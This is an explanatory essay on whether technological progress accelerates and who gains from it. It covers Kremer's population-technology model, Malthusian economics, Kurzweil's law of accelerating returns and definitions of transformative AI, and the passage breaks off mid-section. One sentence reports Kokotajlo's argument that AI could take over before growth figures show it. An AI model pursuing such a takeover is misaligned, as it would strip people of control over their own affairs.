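# Accelerating returns and the social reactor: whether technological progress feeds back on itself, and when its benefits reach ordinary people

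## Growth that speeds up, and what counts as a benefit

Accelerating returns is the idea that technological progress speeds up over time because each advance leaves people better equipped to make the next. One long-standing version of this idea is the population-technology loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas about farming and industry make it possible to feed more people, and the extra people have ideas of their own. The urban theorist Luís Bettencourt describes a related effect in cities, which he calls "social reactors" because they concentrate social contact and so speed up what it produces. Some forecasters now think that AI systems could take the place of the extra people and restart the loop.

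A separate claim is that the gains from progress may reach ordinary people late, or not at all. A growing population can eat up the extra food, and owners of land and machines can keep the extra income. In the British Industrial Revolution, output per worker grew much faster than real wages for decades, a period economic historians call Engels' pause.

These two claims are compatible, though people often set them against each other as optimism against pessimism. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) presents a model of world history in which both hold. In its simplest version, population adjusts at once to the number of people that current technology can support at a fixed income. The population growth rate then rises in proportion to population, while income per person stays the same. Population growth would therefore speed up over the centuries, but people in any one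 century would eat about as well as their grandparents had.

### Kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. If a village clears ten hectares a year, each doubling of its fields takes twice as long as the one before. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, like a savings account at a fixed rate of interest, so every doubling takes the same time. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is the special case in which the percentage rises as a power of the quantity's size. If that power is one, the percentage doubles whenever the quantity doubles.

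The quantities in this table all take 100 years to double for the first time.

| Kind of growth | Length of each doubling, in years | Years to complete ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100, 200, 400, 800 … | 102,300 |
| Exponential | 100, 100, 100, 100 … | 1,000 |
| Super-exponential but not hyperbolic | 100, 50, 33, 25 … | 293 |
| Hyperbolic | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 … | 199.8 |

In the hyperbolic row, the sum 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 never exceeds 200 however many terms are added, so an endless series of doublings fits inside two centuries. The formula 200 / (200 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed, produces the same row. It starts at 1, reaches 2 in year 100 and 4 in year 150, and requires a division by zero in year 200, which is the finite-time singularity. Since nothing real becomes infinite, the formula must stop describing the world at some point before then, but the date gives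 no information about what happens instead.

In the row above it, the doubling times also get shorter, but more slowly (100 years, then a half, a third and a quarter of that). Their sum grows without limit, so the quantity never reaches infinity by a fixed date. To tell from historical evidence whether a curve is heading for infinity by a fixed date, one has to know how steeply the growth rate climbs as the quantity grows, not just that growth has sped up.

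Growth has almost certainly sped up over the long run. In Kremer's table, world population rises from 425 million in 1500 to 900 million in 1800, 1.8 billion in 1920 and 3.7 billion in 1970, so it roughly doubled three times, in 300, 120 and 50 years. He concedes that the older figures contain measurement error but sees little doubt about the direction. Output growth has sped up too. The growth rate of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, according to the data that Davidson (2021) used in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* At those rates, GWP doubles in about 2,300, 230 and 23 years.

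### Ideas, land and the Malthusian economy

The economic case for acceleration starts from a difference between ideas and objects. Two farmers cannot plough separate fields with the same ox at once, but both can follow the same rule for rotating crops. Economists call the ox rival and the rule nonrival, because one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Jones (2019) illustrates the consequence with a computer factory in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that earned Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics. To double output, a firm can build an identical factory across the street, with the same number of workers and the same materials, without inventing the computer again. Doubling the objects therefore doubles output, and improving the design as well more than doubles it. If Y is output, A the stock of ideas and X all the rival inputs, then F(A, 2X) = 2Y, while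 F(2A, 2X) is greater than 2Y. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

An extra computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the first spreadsheet program could do the same for any number of workers. Average income can therefore rise with the total stock of ideas, without more ideas per head. Nonrival ideas can still be unavailable. A patent can keep people from using an idea, and a society can lose one altogether, as happened to Roman concrete. Jones also points out that if a competitive market pays for labor, machines and land at the full value of what each adds, those payments use up all output and leave nothing for the inventor. Inventors can be paid only if someone else receives less than that, so nonrivalry, which makes acceleration possible, also raises the question of who gets the proceeds.

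Land behaves in the opposite way, and for most of history people lived off it. In a Malthusian economy, named after Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument, population rises whenever income exceeds subsistence, and this pushes income back down. In the model in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011), parents spend a fixed share of their income on children. When a new plough or crop raises the harvest, more children survive, more people work the same land, and output per worker falls until each generation only just replaces itself. The income at which this happens equals the cost of raising a child divided by the share of income that parents spend on children. Better technology therefore raises the long-run population but not long-run income per worker.

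### Four things that go by the name of progress

Arguments about whether progress is speeding up, or whether it helps anyone, often slide between four different quantities.

The first is technology, meaning what people know how to do. Nobody can measure this directly, so economists use productivity as a stand-in. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) describes the two usual measures, labour productivity, which is output per hour of work, and total factor productivity, which compares output with both capital and labour. The second is total output, which for the world is GWP. The third is average income, which is total output divided by the number of people. The last is the condition of a typical person, above all their wage and their health.

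A rise in one of these need not lead to a rise in the next. If technology doubles in Ashraf and Galor's model, population and total output eventually double too, but each worker earns the same as before. The typical person is better off only temporarily, while the population is catching up.

Ashraf and Galor looked for this pattern in data on population and income across countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500 CE. A simple comparison would have been misleading, because a dense population might itself produce better technology. They therefore used the date each region took up farming as a proxy for its later technology, and traced that date to the number of wild plant and animal species nearby that people could domesticate, which medieval population levels could not have influenced. Regions with a technological head start had much denser populations. The estimated effect on income per person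 was about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Income figures that old are rough, and failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none, but the gap between the two estimates is wide and in the direction Malthus's theory predicts.

Average income can mislead for a different reason. If nine people earn 10 each and a tenth earns 110, their average income is 20. If the tenth person's income doubles, the average rises to 31, though the other nine still earn 10.

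The mismatch can also favour ordinary people. One of Romer's favourite examples, which Jones retells, is oral rehydration therapy, a few cheap minerals and salts and a little sugar dissolved in water in the right proportions. Diarrhoea used to kill millions of children in developing countries, partly because parents withheld fluids from sick children. The remedy costs so little that it barely registers in output, yet it can save any number of lives. Economists worry that output figures similarly miss some of the benefits of AI. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* discusses work by Coyle and Poquiz on how gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services.

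Whether growth is accelerating depends on the measure. Davidson notes that the growth rate of gross world product has risen enormously over the past 10,000 years, but output per person in the richest countries has grown at a nearly constant rate of about 2% a year for the past 150. Forecasters who extend the longer record expect explosive growth, while those who extend the recent one expect growth to stay near 2%.

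### How forecasters came to measure AI by growth

The dispute over these two records began to matter in practice when people asked how large the effects of AI might be. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced "transformative AI" as a working term at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He meant AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. More specifically, AI could qualify by doing all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition, or by performing, at a cost similar to human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. The term doesn't require the change to be beneficial, so surveillance systems or autonomous weapons could also count if they became its main driver.

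It was also imprecise. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions then in use and found all of them ambiguous. Even the two that referred to the industrial revolution didn't specify what would count as comparable to it. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's, gave a number in the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. She explained that growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1% after it, so she looks for AI that could speed growth up tenfold again. From today's starting point, that means GWP growth of about 20 to 30% a year. At 30%, the world economy would double in well under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

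Her definition, as Kokotajlo quotes it in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, has a condition that people easily overlook. The acceleration is what would follow if people used the software wherever doing so would be profitable. Slow adoption could leave actual growth well below what the AI made possible. Kokotajlo goes further, arguing that AI could take over before GDP accelerates at all, in which case the change would appear in growth figures too late for them to be useful.

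"Explosive growth" refers to growth in the economy itself, whatever the cause. Davidson set the threshold at growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tightened this by requiring GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a crash does not qualify. The same paper put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set a lower bar for transformative AI, requiring productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average (reported in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

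Forecasters use the history of growth to check AI predictions against evidence from outside the field of AI. Davidson argued that if economists had strong grounds to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, that alone would rule out transformative AI in Cotra's sense before then. He concluded that they have no such grounds, because growth rates have risen tenfold more than once and standard growth models allow for another rise if machines can replace human labour. He also found a slowdown towards stagnation highly plausible.

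All these thresholds use GWP, which is a total and doesn't show who receives the gains. GWP grows by 30% whether every household's income rises by 30% or a few thousand shareholders take the whole increase. Muehlhauser, also at Open Philanthropy, used a broader yardstick in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, which charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to convey the scale of change the organisation had in mind. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's report, Korinek asked "growth in what?" and pointed out that economists had defined GDP from an explicitly human-centred perspective.

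Defining transformative AI by its mechanism is more useful for working out who gains. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reserve the term for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own. They find that, under almost any standard assumptions, growth then accelerates sharply and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, falls towards zero. Wages can still rise or fall, because they are a small share of a very large total.

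*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works through a milder case, an "extreme" scenario for 2030, without assigning it a probability. GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI and is growing at 15% a year, while the labour share has fallen from 60% to 45%. The higher GDP and lower labour share together leave workers as a group earning almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while capital owners' income is about 80% higher. Wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, and wages in all other occupations are 34% higher.

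## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known argument that progress feeds on itself comes from outside economics. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on early text-recognition software and electronic synthesizers, proposed a "law of accelerating returns" in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and explained it at length in a 2001 essay. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the historian Henry Adams had already announced a similar "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

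### The argument

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. He adds that progress with any one method follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then leveling off as the method exhausts its potential. Engineers then switch to another method and growth resumes. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it. He concludes that the overall rate of progress rises exponentially, and he applies the law to biological evolution as well as to technology.

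His main evidence is the price of computing. He plotted calculations per second per $1,000 for 49 machines, from the electromechanical calculators used in the 1890 and 1900 US censuses to later machines built with relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

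Kurzweil offers a small model to explain this pattern. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, so dW/dt = kW and growth is exponential. To make the doubling times shrink, he adds total spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially on its own, so that dW/dt = kNW. The growth rate of W is then kN, which also grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls this "double exponential" growth, which is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

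In the population-technology loop, the growth rate depends on the number of people and the curve is a hyperbola. Kurzweil's equations don't include population. Growth in them comes from better tools and bigger budgets, and the budgets rise on a fixed schedule however well the technology does. If the budget N rose in proportion to V instead, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and the formula would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil doesn't want that result. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor for change too fast for present-day humans to comprehend, which he expects around 2045.

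### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end reproduces his figure. The first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the next five years, at eight times the original rate, another 40. The total by 2025 is a century of progress, which matches his claim for that year. Continuing to 2100 gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years, half of them in the 2090s.

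The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rate of progress rises smoothly within each decade, the total drops to about 14,800 years. If the rate doubles every 20 years instead of every ten, the original method gives only 1,240 years. Kurzweil has no firm way to measure the doubling time, because he counts "paradigm shifts", which he says took a century or two around the year 1000 and only a few years by 2001. His assumption implies that progress was four times as fast in 2020 as in 2000, but output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady 2% a year, with no such acceleration.

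### Milestones and stalled technologies

Kurzweil also lists milestones in evolution and history, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and finds that the gaps between them shrink. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter about him, objects that he picked the milestones to fit this pattern. His list leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the railroad, and most of his biological milestones lead up to humans, as if humans were the goal of evolution.

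Kurzweil answers that he found the same trend in milestones from fifteen other sources. This doesn't help much if their compilers also looked back from the present, since people know recent history in more detail than distant history. If someone lists one milestone from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from ten, each gap is a tenth as long as the one before, whatever the true pace of progress. A scholar who drew up such a list in 1500 would have found progress speeding up towards 1500.

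The history of travel is a better test, because speed can be measured. Two hundred years ago nobody could reliably travel faster than a horse, at about 35 miles per hour. Trains, cars, aircraft and rockets then replaced one another as the fastest way to travel, as Kurzweil's argument requires, until the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour in May 1969. No successor to the rocket followed, and according to *Machines of Loving Grace* nobody had travelled faster since.

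Computing has done better, though Kurzweil misjudged which technology would come next. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. His candidates to replace flat silicon chips included carbon nanotubes and three-dimensional silicon, and in 2005 he settled on nanotubes. Nanotubes haven't replaced silicon, but manufacturers now stack silicon in layers. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer on Intel's board, told the chapter's author that the number of transistors in the most advanced packages was still doubling roughly every two years, while the cost per transistor had risen in the most recent generations. Whether Moore's law has ended therefore depends on whether one means the number of transistors or their cost.

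Other parts of computing stalled too. Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, note that processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004, so the projection in Kurzweil's 2005 book was soon wrong. Memory chip capacity had quadrupled every three years for two decades, but only doubled between 2006 and 2010. Hard drives became more expensive after the 2011 floods in Thailand destroyed factories. Computations per dollar, however, kept growing exponentially throughout.

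Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "every aspect" of information technology was growing exponentially. When an earlier critic, Ilkka Tuomi, disputed the exponential trends, Kurzweil replied with two computers he had used. One cost several million dollars in 1967 and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second, and the other cost $2,000 and ran a billion. But Tuomi had denied that computers improved by a constant percentage each year, not that they had improved enormously. Comparing two computers can't show whether the rate was constant, because any number of curves pass through two points.

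### Testing many technologies at once

One way to avoid cherry-picking is to study every technology with usable records. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, including beer, chemicals, solar panels and transistors, each with 10 to 39 years of data on cost and production. They compared several formulas by fitting each one to the data from before a past date and checking its forecasts against what happened next.

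Under the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, so cost = B·e^(−mt), where t is time. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles, so cost = B·x^(−w), where x is the number of units ever made. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a similarly small advantage for Wright's law.

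The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts cost by 20%, and production doubles every two years. Cost then falls by 20% every two years, so one can predict it equally well from elapsed time or total production. The difference matters for Kurzweil because progress seems to come with time under Moore's law, but from people making more under Wright's law. Telling the two apart would require cases where production fell sharply, and Nagy and colleagues found few.

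Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For the other 53, they made thousands of practice forecasts, each from a few years of data, and found that the errors grew predictably as the forecasts reached further ahead. They could then estimate about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The table converts some of their estimates into yearly percentages.

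| Technology | Years of data | Average change in cost per year | Years for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 0.8 |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 1.4 |
| Solar panels | 34 | −10% | 7 |
| PVC plastic | 23 | −7% | 10 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 35 |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | Cost rose |

Kurzweil is right that exponential improvement is common, and it extends well beyond computing. But a fifth of the sample showed no clear improvement, and the true share is probably higher, since people tend to keep long cost records for products that succeed.

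The evidence for his S-curves is weaker. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that apparent S-curves are short stretches of longer exponentials, at least when one follows the best performance in a whole field. Kurzweil could reply that new products are replacing stalled ones within each field. Even so, these studies find a constant yearly rate of improvement. If the cost of solar panels halves every seven years for decades, solar technology is improving, but its rate of improvement isn't increasing.

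### Has computing accelerated?

The long record of computing supports acceleration. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six measures of storage, transmission and calculation, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. All six grew faster than exponentially. They fitted a hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break, but the differences in fit were too small to rank them. The choice matters a great deal for forecasting, because the hyperbola reaches infinity in a finite time, whereas the joined exponentials imply that computing sped up once in the past and give no reason to expect another speed-up.

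Kurzweil's later figures look more like a single speed-up than continual acceleration. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. That is a doubling every 16 months, slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. His new chart of 1939 to 2023 shows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth. The double-exponential formula he fitted in 2001 implies a rise of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, about 20 times the rise he now reports.

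He doesn't present this as a setback. He writes that progress has continued "in defiance of the doubters", noting that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997% and that AI systems can write essays and pass bar exams. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation. Experts in a 2018 survey expected human-level AI around 2060, but by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his date. He now frames the law in terms of information technologies, which he says get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design.

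This law is more defensible, and his forecasts about AI deserve credit. But a steady exponential could explain all these successes, while his figure of 20,000 years requires a rate of progress that keeps rising.

### More computers or better computers

AI companies' computing capacity is growing faster than Kurzweil's price trend. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown could be due to chance or to buyers being between generations of chips. By January 2026 the world's AI computing capacity exceeded that of 15 million Nvidia H100 AI chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15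 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

These figures measure how much computing power companies buy, while Kurzweil's law concerns how much they get per dollar. The first can grow while the second does not. Coal extraction was growing exponentially when Adams based his law on it, yet Farmer and Lafond found no long-run trend in the inflation-adjusted price of coal over 150 years.

For AI, growth in computing performance can be roughly split between bigger budgets and better value. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, while their purchase cost had doubled every 13. Of every 13 doublings in performance, nine came from bigger budgets and four from better value. Performance per dollar rose about 1.3-fold a year, doubling in roughly two and a half years. Kurzweil's doubling time of 16 months is shorter partly because he tracks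 the best value available at each date, whereas Epoch's figures cover the largest machines.

Critics doubt that a trend so dependent on spending counts as accelerating returns. *Machines of Loving Grace* calls Moore's law a case of diminishing returns, because sustaining it took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Kurzweil can answer that his argument included growing resources from the start, but his model assumes that spending grows exponentially without explaining where the money comes from. The process can propel itself only if the income from each generation of computers pays for the next.

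So far, the largest buyers could draw on huge earnings from their existing businesses. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or run down their savings.

Kurzweil argued in 2001 that computing wouldn't approach the physical limits of matter and energy this century. At the rate spending is growing, however, budgets would run out much sooner. In Epoch's figures, the purchase costs of supercomputers grow about 1.9-fold a year. If spending on computing began at 1% of world output and grew at that pace while the economy grew by 3% a year, it would exceed total world output within eight years. Spending can keep up that pace for long only if computers make the economy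 grow far faster, for instance by taking over the research that improves computers.

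## More people, more inventions, more people

Kurzweil's equations take the budget for computing as given. Michael Kremer's model of the feedback loop between population and technology instead derives its input, the number of inventors, from what earlier people invented. It needs three assumptions, about production, population and research.

### Kremer's model line by line

Kremer begins with production:

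Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α)

Y is total output, A the level of technology, p the population and T the amount of land. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and 1% more people produce about α% more output. Similarly, 1% more land produces about (1 − α)% more. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate for land's exponent, 1 − α, since landlords who take a share of the crop usually get less than half of it. That makes α about two-thirds.

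The amount of land is fixed, so one can set T to 1 and ignore it. Dividing output by population then gives income per person, y:

y = A·p^(α−1)

Because α − 1 is negative, income per person falls as more people share the same land. When α is two-thirds, doubling the population without improving technology cuts it by about a fifth.

The second assumption is that the economy is Malthusian and population adjusts at once, so that y always equals a fixed level ȳ. This level need not mean bare survival, only the income at which people just replace themselves. Solving for p gives the population that a given technology can support:

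p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α at two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so doubling technology makes room for eight times as many people. The multiple is large because each additional person lowers everyone's income only slightly, and it takes many of them to cancel out the improvement. For growth rates, the exponent becomes a multiplier:

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

The third assumption concerns research. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, and everyone can use the result. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

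growth rate of A = g·p

Here g is research productivity, the amount that each person adds on average to the yearly growth rate of technology. Putting the last two equations together gives Kremer's main result:

growth rate of p = g·p / (1 − α)

Since g and α are constants, the population growth rate is proportional to population. This is hyperbolic growth with a power of one. If technology improved at a fixed rate regardless of population, population would grow exponentially instead. In biologists' standard model of animals with a limited food supply, growth slows as the animals multiply.

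### An example with real numbers

In Kremer's population table, world population was 425 million in 1500 and grew by 0.249% a year over the following century. Dividing 0.249% by 0.425 billion gives a value for g/(1 − α) of 0.585% a year per billion people. If land's exponent is one-third, technology was improving by about 0.083% a year, a third as fast as population was growing.

Multiplying 0.585% by the population at other dates gives the growth rates that the model predicts.

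| Year | Population (millions) | Predicted growth per year | Observed growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% (used to set the constant) | 0.25% |
| 1600 | 545 | 0.32% | 0.00% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.53% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.95% | 0.83% |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.6% | 1.8% |

A constant set from growth in 1500 predicts a rate fairly close to that of 1950, when there were six times as many people. But the close match depends partly on choosing 1500. Between 1600 and 1650, the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe, the Ming dynasty fell in China, and world population didn't grow at all. A constant set from those years would predict zero growth for ever. The predictions also use the actual population at each date. If the formula ran forward from 1500 on its own, the predicted population would reach infinity around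 1900.

In 1980, population growth was below the prediction because people had become richer, not because of war or disease, as in 1600. Kremer accounts for this in a fuller version of the model, in which population takes time to respond to income. People can multiply only so fast, but the pace of invention keeps rising with their number. Eventually population can't keep up, income climbs above ȳ, and richer parents have fewer children, so new inventions no longer lead to more people.

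### How much old ideas help with new ones

The research equation contains an assumption that is easy to miss. It says that a given number of people improve technology by a given *percentage*, so inventors who start from better technology make larger advances in absolute terms. The economist Charles Jones called this arbitrary in 1992 and proposed a more general ideas production function, an equation for how fast technology improves given the number of researchers and the technology already reached. In its broadest form it is

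dA/dt = g·p^ψ·A^φ

The left-hand side is the absolute improvement in technology per year. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects the search for more. If φ is 1, improvements grow in proportion to what people already know, as in Kremer's simple version. If φ is 0, earlier inventions neither help nor hinder, and each researcher adds the same amount. If φ is negative, earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries. The exponent ψ (psi) describes how researchers affect one another. It is above 1 if they stimulate each other and below 1 if they duplicate each other's work.

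In a Malthusian economy, growth still accelerates when φ is 0, even though a fixed yearly improvement is a shrinking percentage of an improving technology. Suppose population has doubled. With α at two-thirds, technology must have improved by 26% to support the extra people, since 1.26 cubed is 2. Twice as many inventors now add twice as much each year to a base that is 26% larger, so technology grows at 2/1.26, or 1.59, times its earlier rate. The growth rate of population rises by the same factor. In general, with φ at 0 and ψ at 1, the growth rate of population is proportional to p^α instead of p. This acceleration is slower, but it is still hyperbolic and still ends in a finite-time singularity.

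For other values, population growth is proportional to p raised to the power ψ − (1 − α)(1 − φ). If ψ is 1 and land's exponent is one-third, this power is positive as long as φ is above −2. Growth would stop speeding up only if new ideas became much harder to find, because a small improvement in technology brings so many new inventors. Once population stops responding to technology, this effect disappears, and if φ is below 1, technology can keep growing steadily only if the number of researchers grows too.

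The general equation also allows an explanation of history in which population has no effect on technology. If ψ is 0 and φ is about 4, technology speeds up by feeding on itself, and population follows. Kremer rejects this explanation because it implies much faster growth in the 20th century than actually occurred. With φ at 4, the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have made it improve eight times as fast. In fact, growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the 19th century and certainly didn't exceed 3.5% in the 20th. He concludes that φ is at most 1. If population growth has historically been roughly proportional to population, ψ must then be about 1 or more.

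Kremer then estimates both exponents by combining this historical pattern with modern growth of 2% a year in technology and 1% in population. He gets φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5, which would mean that doubling the number of people multiplies the flow of ideas by 2.3. These estimates are fragile because they assume the same two exponents describe both Stone Age toolmakers and industrial laboratories.

### Inventors or necessity

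The premise that more people make more inventions goes back to the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon, who argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Kuznets thought that each person would also become more inventive, because a larger population allows closer intellectual contact and more specialisation. He pointed to the concentration of innovation in cities.

China and India are the obvious counterexamples. For much of the 20th century they had huge populations but low incomes, and they produced little research for their size. Part of Kremer's answer is that ideas cross borders. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it was rich because it could use other countries' inventions. The model therefore applies to the whole group of people who can learn from one another, and does not predict which country within that group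 will grow fastest.

He also allows research productivity to depend on income, since hungry or uneducated people have less opportunity to invent. Suppose g is proportional to y^δ, where δ measures how much income matters. If a change in family customs adds 1% to the population, income per person falls by about a third of 1%, and each person's inventiveness falls by δ/3 percent. Total invention declines only if δ is above 3, that is, if inventiveness rises faster than the cube of income. Kremer says a policy of encouraging births might slow invention for this reason. The loop still works over the long run, because population then grows in response to better technology and income stays at ȳ, so each person is as inventive as before.

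The Danish economist Ester Boserup gave a different reason for expecting technology to advance with population. She argued that people adopt new methods when they have become too numerous to live by the old ones. Ronald Lee combined her idea with Malthus's in a 1988 model that also produces accelerating growth, and Kremer's simple model closely resembles it. Both explanations predict that technology rises with population, so that pattern isn't evidence for one over the other. If scarcity drives invention, though, rising incomes should weaken the incentive to invent, but incomes and the pace of invention have mostly risen together. Kremer takes this as evidence for the explanation that a larger population produces more inventors.

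Boserup's mechanism also has a gap, because hungry people can do things besides invent. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) points out that they can move away, trade with their neighbours or eat more of the foods they had neglected. But the paper mainly argues against the other explanation, the claim that population size alone makes a society's technology more complex.

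### Lands that the sea cut off

The premise is hard to test because population and technology can each increase the other. A large society may have good tools because it had more people to invent them, or it may be large because good tools helped it produce more food. A test needs a difference in population that technology didn't cause.

Kremer found a natural experiment in the end of the last Ice Age. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If the regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors from the start and should have pulled ahead during the thousands of years without contact.

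By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities, farms and calendars. Mainland Australia, whose people lived by hunting and gathering, came third. Tasmania came fourth, because its people lacked mainland tools such as the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had nothing to do with technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

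Kremer also used the model to calculate the population density each region should have reached by 1500. He chose the value of g/(1 − α) that reproduces the Old World's density.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Estimated people per km², 1500 | Calculated people per km², 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the constant) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
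| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The calculation correctly shows population density in Australia and Tasmania barely changing from the assumed starting value of 0.031, although Australia is more than 100 times as large as Tasmania. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density. It also requires a constant of 3.35% per billion people, nearly six times the 0.585% from the example for 1500. Kremer suggests that the starting population may have been larger than he assumed, and that he should perhaps have counted sub-Saharan Africa separately because so little technology crossed the Sahara. With both changes, the calculated density for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

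The ranking is better evidence than the calculation, but it comes from only five places, and those places differed in more than their number of inventors. A larger landmass probably contains more of the domesticable species that Ashraf and Galor linked to early farming, so more land could have helped technology advance even if more people did not. Kremer's case is strongest against the idea that technology improved everywhere on its own schedule. Isolation clearly mattered. The sea separated Britain from the continent around 5500 BCE, and immigrants later brought farming and metalworking there.

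### Did Tasmanians lose their tools?

Kremer's comparison requires only that Tasmania progressed slowly. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich went further in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). He argued that over about 8,000 years Tasmanians lost a series of valuable skills, probably including those needed to make bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs.

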